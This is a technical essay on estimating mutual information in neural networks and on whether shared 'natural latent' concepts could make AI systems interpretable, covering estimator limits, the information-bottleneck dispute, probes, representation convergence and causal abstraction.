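We could calculate every entropy exactly in the examples so far, but only because we knew the probabilities, which we don't for the images or texts that a neural network processes. We have only a finite sample of inputs and, for each input, the network's activations, which are the numbers its artificial neurons output. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so a layer's activations T are a summary of the input X. To measure how much information T keeps about X, or about some target Y, we have to estimate I(X;T) or I(T;Y) from the samples.

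### Binning and nearest neighbours

The simplest method, binning, divides the range of each activation into intervals and counts how often each combination of intervals occurs. The plug-in estimate treats these frequencies as the true probabilities in the entropy formula.

This works only if there are many more samples than combinations. Suppose X and Y are independent strings of 20 fair bits, and we draw 1,000 pairs. Nearly all the strings are different, so each value of X seems to determine Y. The plug-in estimate is therefore about log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits, although the true mutual information is zero. If Y were a copy of X, the estimate would still be about 10 bits, although the true value would be 20.

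Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, tested the plug-in estimate on strings of independent bits with known entropy. With 1,000 samples, the estimate was already too low at about eight bits, and for longer strings it levelled off at log₂ N, where N is the number of samples. They conclude that 10,000 samples are enough for a layer of at most ten neurons, even if each neuron can only output 0 or 1. Layers in large language models have thousands of neurons.

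The nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004) does without fixed bins. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other sample, taking X and Y together. It then counts how many samples are within that distance in X alone (call this a) and in Y alone (b). The estimate is

ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(a + 1) + ψ(b + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. If X and Y are strongly dependent, samples that are close in X are also close in Y, so the counts are small and the estimate is large. But the counts cannot fall much below k, so this estimate can't exceed ln N either. (Natural logarithms give information in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.)

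### Trained bounds

Newer methods train a second network to distinguish real pairs of X and Y from shuffled pairs, in which each x comes with the y of another sample. The second network gives every pair a score f(x,y). For any such scores,

I(X;Y) ≥ average of f over real pairs − ln (average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

in nats, with equality for the best possible f. MINE, a method that Belghazi and colleagues published in 2018, trains the network to make the right side as large as possible.

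The inequality holds for true averages, but samples can miss the rare pairs that dominate the average of e^f. If Y is a copy of a 20-bit string, a shuffled pair matches only about once in a million draws. If a network scores matching pairs 1,000 and all others zero, the estimate will therefore be 1,000 nats on most samples, although the true value is about 14. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* shows that MINE's variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. In its tests, existing estimators violated basic rules such as the data processing inequality.

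InfoNCE, which comes from work by Oord and colleagues on contrastive predictive coding, is more stable but has a ceiling. It takes a batch of K real pairs and, for each x, asks the network to pick out its partner from the K values of y. The estimate in bits is

log₂ K + average of log₂ [ e^f(xi,yi) / Σ e^f(xi,yj) ]

where Σ adds up over all K candidates yj. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct partner. It is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the estimate can never exceed log₂ K. A batch of 256 pairs gives at most 8 bits. To measure the 20 bits shared by a string and its copy, we would need a batch of more than a million.

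### What a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos proved that better estimators can't remove this limit. Take any method that turns N sample pairs into a lower bound on the mutual information, and suppose that the bound is correct with probability at least 99% whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, the bound it gives will then, with probability at least 96%, be no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

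A million samples can therefore guarantee at most about 47 bits.

The reason is that a small sample from a huge set of possibilities usually looks the same as one from a merely large set. Suppose X is a string of 100 random bits and Y is a copy, so they share 100 bits. If X instead comes from a fixed stock of 50 million randomly chosen strings, X and Y share at most 25.6 bits. Someone who draws 1,000 pairs from this stock has only a 1% chance of seeing any string twice. Without a repeat, the sample looks like one of fresh random strings. A method that is reliable for the stock must therefore give a lower bound of at most 25.6 bits, and it will usually do the same when the true value is 100.

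The theorem only concerns guarantees, so an estimate without one can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's average logarithmic loss from the first's. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference could be too high or too low, but in their synthetic tests this method did better than the trained lower bounds.

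Assumptions about the data can also make estimation easier. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) reports reliable estimates for synthetic data with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples, provided that a few hidden variables account for the dependence. This assumption is reasonable if the data have a good small summary, but less useful for finding out whether they have one.

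### Networks without noise

A deeper problem, which even unlimited data would not fix, is that I(X;T) is often infinite. Most trained networks compute their activations without randomness, so I(X;T) = H(T). If the input varies continuously, the activations usually do too, and H(T) is then infinite because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits.

If the inputs come from a finite list, I(X;T) is finite but usually constant. Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs and the neurons use tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. For almost all weights (the numbers the network learns), no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, so every layer has 12 bits of information about the input before, during and after training. This is true even of narrow layers, since a single real number can take 4,096 different values.

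Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that any change in an estimate of I(X;T) while such a network is learning comes from the method of estimation. Binning, for example, measures the entropy of the binned activations, which depends on the width of the bins.

### The dispute over training phases

This matters for a well-known attempt to explain deep learning with the information bottleneck. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 bits into two classes. They divided each activation's range into 30 bins and tracked each layer's mutual information with the input and with the class during training, averaging over 50 networks with different random starts.

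Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases of training. In the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the class. Over the following thousands of passes, the layers lost information about the input. The two researchers believed this second phase, compression, largely explained how deep networks avoid overfitting, which means learning the training examples without learning the general rule. They attributed compression to the randomness of the training method, which calculates each update from a small random batch of examples.

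In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result with tanh, but it disappeared when they switched to the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They explained the difference with a single neuron that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and applies tanh. With 30 bins, a weight of 1 spreads the outputs widely and gives an estimate of 4.88 bits. A weight of 10 pushes most outputs close to −1 or 1 and gives only 2.04 bits, and still larger weights bring the estimate down toward 1 bit. The true mutual information is infinite in every case. Weights tend to grow during training, so a tanh network appears to compress.

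Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes compression and whether compression helps networks generalise. Networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, which removes the randomness. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and some compressed while overfitting. In one experiment, only 30 of a linear network's 100 inputs were relevant to the task. The network's total information about the input, I(X;T), rose throughout training, while its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. Measuring I(X;T) alone would not have revealed that the network was learning to ignore them.

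Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information finite by adding a little random noise to every neuron during both training and use. Some of these networks compressed, which happened when inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise blurred them into one cluster. A tanh network that compressed classified 97% of test patterns correctly, while a version with constrained weights classified 98% correctly without compressing. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had been measuring clustering.

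Their method needs a very large number of samples, even for a small network. For a network with no more than 12 neurons in any layer, their theorem required four billion samples for an error of about 10%, although in practice the estimates were stable with four million. When they instead applied binning to a larger network for recognising handwritten digits, the estimate was about log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, for every layer at every stage of training, because nearly every one of the 10,000 images had its own combination of bins, even with only two bins per neuron.

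Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, used networks whose numbers can take only a limited set of values, so that they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but whether the hidden layers did so depended on the activation function. Binning alone therefore does not explain the original finding, but the finding did not hold for every network. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes later studies that found compression in ReLU networks when the input contained irrelevant information, and in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

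Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, and measured only layers small enough for the plug-in estimate to be reliable. Most of these layers lost at least a quarter of their information about the input during training. In one network trained on handwritten digits, a layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that it had almost reduced the images to one pattern per digit. More compression did not consistently go with better performance on new data, and the relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the constraint on the weights.

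The evidence suggests that many networks compress under some definition of the information, but that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Some researchers still use the two phases as a general description of learning, as in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), but the evidence does not support so strong a claim.

### Probes and usable information

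To find out whether a layer represents a concept, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. For example, a probe might predict whether a photograph contains a dog. A successful probe shows that the layer has information about the concept, but not necessarily how much.

By the data processing inequality, however, no layer can have more information about dogs than the pixels do. A layer that gives every input different activations has exactly as much information as the pixels, even in an untrained network with random weights. Mutual information therefore cannot explain why probes often work better on later layers than on raw pixels. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby similarly note that randomly reassigning the input patterns leaves mutual information unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one.

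What changes between layers is how easily a limited predictor can find the information. Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information about Y that a class of predictors V can extract from X as

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that a predictor in V can achieve given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but it may be much lower if V contains only linear predictors, for example.

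Encryption shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a computer encrypts a random 100-bit message by a fixed, publicly known procedure that turns every message into a different ciphertext. The mutual information between the ciphertext and the message is 100 bits, because someone with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message and find the one that produces this ciphertext. If the encryption is good, predictors that must finish in a reasonable time can extract almost none of those bits. (The encrypted letter in the discussion of synergy had no information about the message on its own, because its key was random and unknown.) Decrypting the ciphertext adds no mutual information, but it raises the usable information from almost zero to 100 bits.

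A network can do the same on a small scale. Suppose the input is two fair bits, A and B, and the concept is whether they differ. The input determines the concept, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe on A and B does no better than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If a hidden layer keeps A and B and adds a neuron that computes their product, A·B, the concept equals A + B − 2A·B, so a linear probe can extract the whole bit. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, although mutual information cannot, by the data processing inequality.

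A probe's result depends on V. A sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data could recover from the first layer anything that the input determines, but the result would mostly reflect what the probe computed. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network itself uses the information.

For a fixed class V, however, we can estimate usable information from samples. If we know the entropy of a concept, we can subtract from it a trained probe's average loss on new data. On average, this estimate is no higher than the true mutual information, and it can be negative if the probe has overfitted its training examples.

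### Learning the common variable

The Gács–Körner common information belongs to an actual variable, the largest one that each of two parts determines. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, train a neural network to find it. An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input as a small set of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Theirs takes two images, X1 and X2, and works as follows:

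1. A separate encoder for each image produces common numbers and private numbers.
2. A penalty pushes the two encoders to produce the same common numbers, so that either image alone is enough to determine them.
3. The network reconstructs both images. In each training step, it takes the common numbers from one encoder chosen at random.
4. Information in the private numbers costs more than information in the common ones, so the network has a reason to store shared information only in the common numbers.

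Kleinman and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the Gács–Körner variable if the networks can express any function. The proof assumes a penalty below 1 for private information, but their experiments used 10, so evidence that the method works in practice has to come from tests with known answers.

In one test, each pair of images shows an object with the same size, shape and viewing angle but independently chosen colours for the floor, wall and object. There are 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 angles, so the images share log₂ (8 × 4 × 15) = 8.91 bits. Probes recovered nearly all of this from the common numbers and nothing about the colours. In another test, the images share one of 3 shapes, 6 sizes and 40 angles, but the object's position differs. The results in bits were:

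| Test | True shared information | Usable information in the common numbers | The autoencoder's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 8.91 | 8.54 | 15.0 |
| Flat shapes | 9.49 | 6.87 | 9.57 |

The autoencoder's own measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises stored information during training. Kleinman and colleagues state that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information. It is nearly correct for the flat shapes, but 68% too high for the coloured objects. The probes give a lower bound. Most of their shortfall on the flat shapes is in the angle, where they found 2.88 of 5.32 bits. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

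A third test used pairs of images of the same handwritten digit, each rotated by a random amount. The common numbers encoded the digit, and the private numbers encoded the rotation. A contrastive method, which learns only what two images have in common, also encoded the digit but discarded the rotation.

These tests cannot show that the network finds the Gács–Körner information in particular, because the private features are independent, which makes the Gács–Körner measure, the mutual information and the Wyner measure equal. Kleinman and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the colours in one image limit the possible colours in the other. This adds mutual information between the images without adding to what can be worked out from either image alone. The network still kept the colours out of the common numbers, but for this version they report only which numbers helped predict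 each feature, not amounts in bits.

They argue that the Gács–Körner measure is better than mutual information for finding discrete features. Suppose two sensors record the same bit, each with a little noise, and the noises are correlated. Making the noises more alike can raise the mutual information without limit, even though the shared feature is still one bit. But if the noise is Gaussian, the exact Gács–Körner measure is zero. In practice, the network can still find the bit because the penalty for disagreement between its encoders is finite.

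### Measurements on language models

Most recent studies of language models convert activations into a small number of discrete values before measuring mutual information. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) does this with the internal vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). It then takes the overall entropy of these vectors and subtracts their entropy given the token alone, or given the token and up to three tokens before it. The difference is the information the vectors contain about that stretch of text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trains a separate model to replace blocks of activations with discrete codes, then measures the mutual information between the codes for different parts of the computation. Both measurements apply to the discrete values, so a finer or coarser discretization could give a different number of bits.

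*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses mutual information to look for groups among AI agents. For each pair of language models, it samples 32 neurons from each, divides every activation into eight bins, and averages the estimates over all 1,024 pairs of neurons. In its experiments with smaller agents, it samples eight neurons from each and uses 150 episodes per measurement. With only 150 episodes, even two independent neurons would have an estimated mutual information of about a quarter of a bit if their activations filled all eight bins evenly. This bias matters less for comparing pairs of agents, since it affects every pair. Averaging over single neurons also misses any information that only a combination of neurons reveals.

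Some models contain variables that are already discrete. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) estimates the mutual information between the choices in different layers by counting them over a large set of tokens. In a model with 24 layers, the choices in the first seven had high mutual information with one another, while those around layer 11 had less with either the early or the late layers. The paper uses these values mainly for qualitative comparison.

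The text itself is also discrete. *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models* (2026) studies models that start with hidden positions in a sequence and fill them in gradually. It trains a network to predict the mutual information between any two positions, given what the model has already filled in. These values measure the dependence between parts of the sequence as the model generates it, not how much information about the sequence the model's activations contain.

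## The argument that shared summaries make AI systems interpretable

Interpretability research studies what the activity inside a neural network represents and how it produces the output. A probe can show that a layer has information about dogs, but only if someone thinks to test for them. If the structure of the world determines which summaries a good predictor must contain, researchers would know in advance what to look for.

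The argument for this has five premises:

1. The system and people make the same predictions about some parts of the world.
2. Those parts have an approximate natural latent, which people use as a concept.
3. The system's model explains the dependence between the parts, as people's models do.
4. Researchers can locate the corresponding variable in the network.
5. The network acts on that variable.

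The translation theorem applies when people and the AI system make the same predictions, a natural latent exists, and the system's model contains a mediator. Under these conditions, people's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the system's variables, up to a small error. Once researchers have located the concept, they can read its value. If the network's behaviour also depends on it, they can change that behaviour by changing the value.

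In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) wants to use this to align AI. He plans to understand abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable, then look through a system's concepts for a good alignment target, something people would want the system to pursue. The last step is to "retarget the search" by pointing the system's own planning process at that concept. The plan therefore depends on all five premises and on finding such a concept.

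### Making the same predictions

The best example of shared predictions is again a box of gas, in which collisions soon erase all useful information except the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth stresses that this is a fact about the gas and limits a human, an alien and a superintelligence equally. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who had worked on the same idea independently, agrees about the gas. He thinks the forecast doesn't improve over a wide range of intelligence, between understanding the physics and being able to simulate every molecule.

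Few things people care about are as simple as a gas in equilibrium. The translation theorem also assumes that both sides assign exactly the same probabilities, and the example of tiny mixtures showed that near agreement is not always enough. A capable AI system is useful partly because it predicts some things better than people do, and on those things its probabilities differ from theirs.

But people can find their own concepts in a better predictor under a weaker assumption. Suppose an AI system has discovered that two of the three sensors share a power supply, which gives them the same noise bit N, while people believe the noises are independent. In people's model, the two sensors share 2 bits, the light and the door (S, T). In the system's model, they share 3 bits, (S, T, N). People's summary can still be read off either sensor, so it is redundant under the system's probabilities too,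 and any mediator in the system's model must determine it. People's summary does not determine the system's, because (S, T) does not determine N, so a system can have all of people's concepts and also some that people lack.

This does not help if the system has learned that a human concept is a mistake. Doctors might believe that either of two symptoms reveals the same disease, when the symptoms rarely occur together. The disease is then not redundant under the system's probabilities, and nothing guarantees that the system represents it.

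### Whether the parts have natural latents

Soares uses windows as his test case. Someone who forgot everything about one window could still guess a lot about its height and tint from other windows, so these properties might count as redundant information. But he found that Wentworth's resampling theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, and there are finitely many windows. The later theorems on natural latents partly address this problem, because they hold for finite systems and have explicit error bounds. They do not show that windows, or any everyday objects, have a natural latent with small errors.

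Soares made a similar complaint about another of Wentworth's results, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The theorem shows that if a large system has a small summary of everything the system reveals about some hidden parameters, then most of the system's variables follow a simple type of probability distribution. Soares wanted to know why such small summaries exist so often, but the theorem assumes that they exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

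Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables, as with the two particles whose redundancy disappears in other coordinates. Wentworth again replied that physics is local. Nobody would choose variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and an animal's senses don't mix them that way either. People may still describe each patch differently, but this doesn't change what the patches share.

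Chan, Lang and Jenner were not convinced. Physicists reasonably describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and those variables are not local. A series of small local changes of description, each overlapping the last, can also add up to one that mixes many variables.

Another worry is that some concepts seem to involve no shared information. A commenter asked Wentworth whether "blob of random noise" would count as an abstraction. We can't learn anything about one blob's particles from another's, yet people put both blobs in the same category. Wentworth answered that if the blobs have the same average and spread, those are the shared information. If they have nothing in common, he said, the category is not a natural abstraction, at least in terms of information theory. He expected the theory would eventually have to go beyond mutual information, especially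 for mathematical concepts.

Whether parts of a noisy image share information depends on what else the image could have been. Suppose a screen always shows static, with every pixel an independent fair coin flip. The left and right halves share no information. But if the screen is blank half the time, one can tell almost perfectly from either half whether it shows static, and the halves are independent given that fact. "Static" is now a natural latent with one bit of entropy. This justifies the category when noise is one of several possibilities, but it doesn't explain why static on this screen is the same kind of thing as static on an unrelated one. Two independent screens share no information, and the common category comes from the person who compares them.

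### Whether the network explains the dependence

A network that predicts one part from another always contains a mediator. Suppose it predicts X2 from X1, and everything it uses passes through a layer L. The prediction depends only on L, so X1 and X2 are independent given L under the network's probabilities, which makes L a mediator. Any natural latent of the two parts is therefore a function of L.

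This makes the premise easy to satisfy, but the conclusion is uninformative if L is a copy of X1, as it was for Alice and Bob. The guarantee is stronger when L can hold little else. For two of the original sensors, a layer that holds only 2 bits and predicts perfectly must be (S, T), apart from relabelling.

The premise also assumes that training finds the dependence. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* points out that networks learn by small local improvements, and that for some patterns a partial solution doesn't improve performance. One example is the task of reporting whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. A network that has identified all but one of the bits in the subset still does no better than guessing, and the training time grows exponentially with the size of the solution. Two systems with different training could therefore learn different summaries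 of the same data, even if a single summary would serve both best.

### Similar geometry in separately trained networks

If natural latents shape what networks learn, separately trained networks should end up with similar summaries. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that Wentworth's research had produced no major experiments on this. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments only as far as they helped him find the right answers, not to produce a proof that would stand up to critics.

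Other researchers had already compared networks, with mixed results. Image networks often have similar circuits and strongly correlated neurons, but Li and colleagues found some features that appeared in only one network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on a mathematical task and found that the networks learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

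In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and improve, whether they learn from text, images or other data. They named it after Plato's theory that visible things are shadows of ideal forms. Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions:

1. Give each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model, and record the activations.
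2. For each picture, find the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision model. Do the same for its caption in the language model.
3. Count what fraction of the ten neighbours are the same, and average over all the pairs.

Language models that predicted text better had higher scores. Huh and colleagues also reported convergence on measures that compare the arrangement of all the inputs.

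*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks can look more similar by chance. The first is width. Many overall measures add up squared covariances between the activations of one network and those of the other. With n inputs, each pair of unrelated activations contributes about 1/(n − 1) by chance, and wider networks have more pairs. Under centred kernel alignment, a common measure, two networks that output independent Gaussian noise score about d/(n + d), where d is their width. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. The neighbour score expected by chance is only 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

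Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They then set to zero any score typical of shuffled data. Most of the convergence on overall measures disappeared. The networks still matched on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

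Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even that. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose. They kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged the collection from which the neighbours came:

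| Pictures to choose from | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, did not lose agreement in this way. The scores for pictures and captions stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of its size. Better language models and more detailed captions did not produce agreement on fine detail, and the trend toward higher scores for better language models levelled off with recent models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. They also think the neighbour agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is the same coarse overlap, because those tests also used small collections.

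None of these scores measures information in bits, so a falling score does not prove that the networks share less information. Suppose two networks sort pictures into the same categories of equal size, but arrange the pictures within each category independently. With 1,024 pictures, 14 categories would give a score of about 10/72, or 0.14, close to the measured 0.135. Knowing a picture's category would then provide 3.8 bits. With 15 million pictures, a score of 0.008 would need about 12,000 categories, or 13.6 bits. This model is too crude for a real estimate (with one neighbour and 1,024 pictures it predicts 0.014, against a measured 0.058), but it shows that a much lower score can go with more shared information.

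Equal information does not imply similar geometry. If two networks each give every picture its own pattern of activations, either pattern identifies the picture, so both networks have the same information about which picture was shown. Yet the pictures closest to a given picture in one network may match those closest to it in the other no more often than chance. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* similarly distinguishes neighbour scores from model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests whether the combination works. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats every such measure as a separate criterion, so two models can meet some and fail others.

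Comparisons between networks also leave out people, although the argument is about human concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes comparing networks with brain activity. If brains share the same representation of reality, whatever makes networks more similar to each other should also make them more similar to brain activity. A positive result would show only that their geometry is similar, so researchers would still have to show that the network has a variable matching a particular human concept.

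The results of Koepke and colleagues fit the theory of natural latents better than they fit the Platonic hypothesis. A natural latent of a picture and its caption can contain only what someone could recover from either one alone. If the caption doesn't mention the car's pose, the latent cannot contain it. The theory therefore predicts agreement about the kind of car but does not predict agreement about the pose. But it also predicts agreement about everything the captions do determine, and the neighbour scores do not test that.

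### Finding the variable

Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that Wentworth's results are all about information, not how a system encodes it. People who hope to recognise their own concepts in an AI system expect the translation to be fairly easy, but as the encryption example showed, a variable can contain all the information about a concept in a form that nobody can decode. Wentworth agreed completely and said this had become his main work. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still lists which representations are natural as an open problem.

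Even without encryption, a natural latent may not separate concepts as people do. In the sensor example, one network might store the light and the door as two bits, while another might store the door and whether those two bits differ. Both networks have the same natural latent, because each pair of bits determines the other, but a linear probe for the light succeeds on the first network and does no better than guessing on the second.

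Wentworth's partial solution is to compare different chunks of the world. If another sensor detects the light but not the door, the natural latent it shares with any of the original sensors is the light alone. This gives a reason to treat the light as a separate concept, but it does not force the network to store it separately.

Wentworth would therefore also like to work in the other direction, by training networks of several architectures on data from the physical world, seeing how they store it, and looking for general laws. With such laws, researchers could read natural abstractions out of a network without knowing those abstractions beforehand. He considers this approach much less developed than the study of physical systems.

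Chan, Lang and Jenner think existing interpretability research is making progress. Researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so by tracing how the network transforms them, they can test guesses about what its internal activations mean. Wentworth objects that we already know a neural network's full circuit and understand its inputs, so if that were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. In his view, the method has worked for small, simple circuits, such as those that detect edges in images, but fails in later layers. Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that the method gets harder to apply as circuits grow, but they see finding circuits and working out what they mean as one task.

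Estimates of mutual information are unreliable for layers with thousands of neurons, so in practice researchers use probes to look for concepts. Finding a concept with a probe doesn't establish whether the network uses it.

### Information without influence

A neuron can carry information about the light without influencing a network's output. For example, a small network takes two of the sensors as input and outputs whether the light is on. One neuron, h1, copies the first sensor's reading, and another, h2, copies the second sensor's reading. The output copies h1 and does not use h2.

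Each neuron has one bit of information about the light and one bit about the output, and a probe can read the light from either one without error. To find out which one the network uses, we can run it on two inputs and copy a neuron's value from the second run into the first. If the network uses that neuron to represent the light, the output should match the light from the second run.

| Neuron | Information about the light | Information about the output | Output reports the light from the second run |
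|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% of the time |
| h2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% of the time |

Replacing h2 never changes the output. The 50% for h2 is pure coincidence, because the light is the same in both runs half the time.

Natural latents make this problem more common because they are redundant by definition. A network that takes input from many parts of the world will have the same information in many places, and only some of those places need to affect what it does.

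Redundancy can also hide influence. If the network reads all three sensors, copies the light into three neurons and takes a majority vote, replacing any one neuron never changes the output. A researcher who tests the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, but replacing any two changes the vote.

### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of such tests. The tests compare a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, with a simpler one that people can understand. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if interventions on the two have matching effects. Copying values from one run into another, as in the example above, is called an interchange intervention.

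Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a task with four shapes, each a square, a triangle or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to do the same, with four neurons for each pair.

In the input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". In a second input, square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. Suppose the values of the four neurons for the first pair are copied from the network's run on the second input into its run on the original. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "true", and the network's output does. The task has 81 possible inputs, which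 gives 6,561 such combinations for each pair of shapes, and the network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which both models give the same output. If the two runs always use the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs, which gives no information about the internal mechanism.

In a trained network, one neuron often helps represent several concepts, so replacing whole neurons may mix those concepts up. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns a rotation of a layer's activations and intervenes on directions in the rotated space. They used it to find the matching algorithm in a network that had learned the shapes task by itself.

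With a more flexible translation, we can "find" a concept that the network has not yet computed. Suppose a network receives two bits, A and B, and outputs whether they differ. We can describe the input just as completely by B and D, where D is 1 if the bits differ. If we copy D from another run while keeping B fixed, A changes when necessary and the network always outputs the new D. The intervention accuracy is 100%, even though we located D in the raw input, before the network computed anything. No rotation of A and B produces D, so restricting the method to rotations prevents this particular mistake. But Geiger and colleagues do not want to assume that rotations always suffice, because some networks may store features in ways that a rotation cannot separate. As with probes, the result depends on how much of the computation the researcher's own translation performs.

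Intervening on a summary, unlike only observing it, raises another problem. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds. One kind lowers the rate of heart disease and the other raises it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind increases.

In the main example, two insurance companies each sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap plan and 10% of the time under the other. Both cheap plans are equally common overall, so someone who knows only that a customer has a cheap plan correctly forecasts a 50% chance of success. But if someone moves a customer to "a cheap plan", the chance becomes 90% or 10%, depending on which one. The chance also depends on who chooses the plan. Among the cheap plans that the more reputable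 company sells, 74% of claims succeed, compared with 26% at the other company.

Existing definitions of causal abstraction do not allow two detailed states to share a summary value if their effects differ. Xia and Bareinboim relax this requirement by treating an intervention on the summary as a random choice among the detailed states behind it. The definition of a natural latent does not rule out differences in effect, because mediation and redundancy are conditions on observed probabilities, not on the results of interventions. For example, a probe might label two states of a network "dog" even though they lead to different behaviour when a researcher sets them by hand.

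Neural networks are at least a good place to apply the theory, because researchers know every weight and can set every activation. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) contrast them with the weather and the brain, where scientists do not know the detailed model. But Lorenz and Tull also find no consensus about which of several related notions of causal abstraction fits which situation, so "the network acts on this concept" does not yet have one agreed meaning.

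### Choosing a target among the concepts

Chan, Lang and Jenner describe an especially fortunate possibility in which human values are natural abstractions that most AI systems learn. Even simple alignment methods might then work. If a system has no concept of human values, there is no such concept to direct it toward, but it would still be easier to understand if it shared ordinary concepts with us, such as trees and cars.

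A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubts that we are in the fortunate case. Concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and so may the way people revise their values as they learn and reflect. One could instead point the system at whatever people would want after enough reflection, but the commenter doesn't expect it to learn that concept without being taught. Soares has a similar doubt, because he expects a great many natural abstractions once the definition is loose enough to include windows, and thinks the ones a mind pays attention to will depend on its architecture, training and goals.

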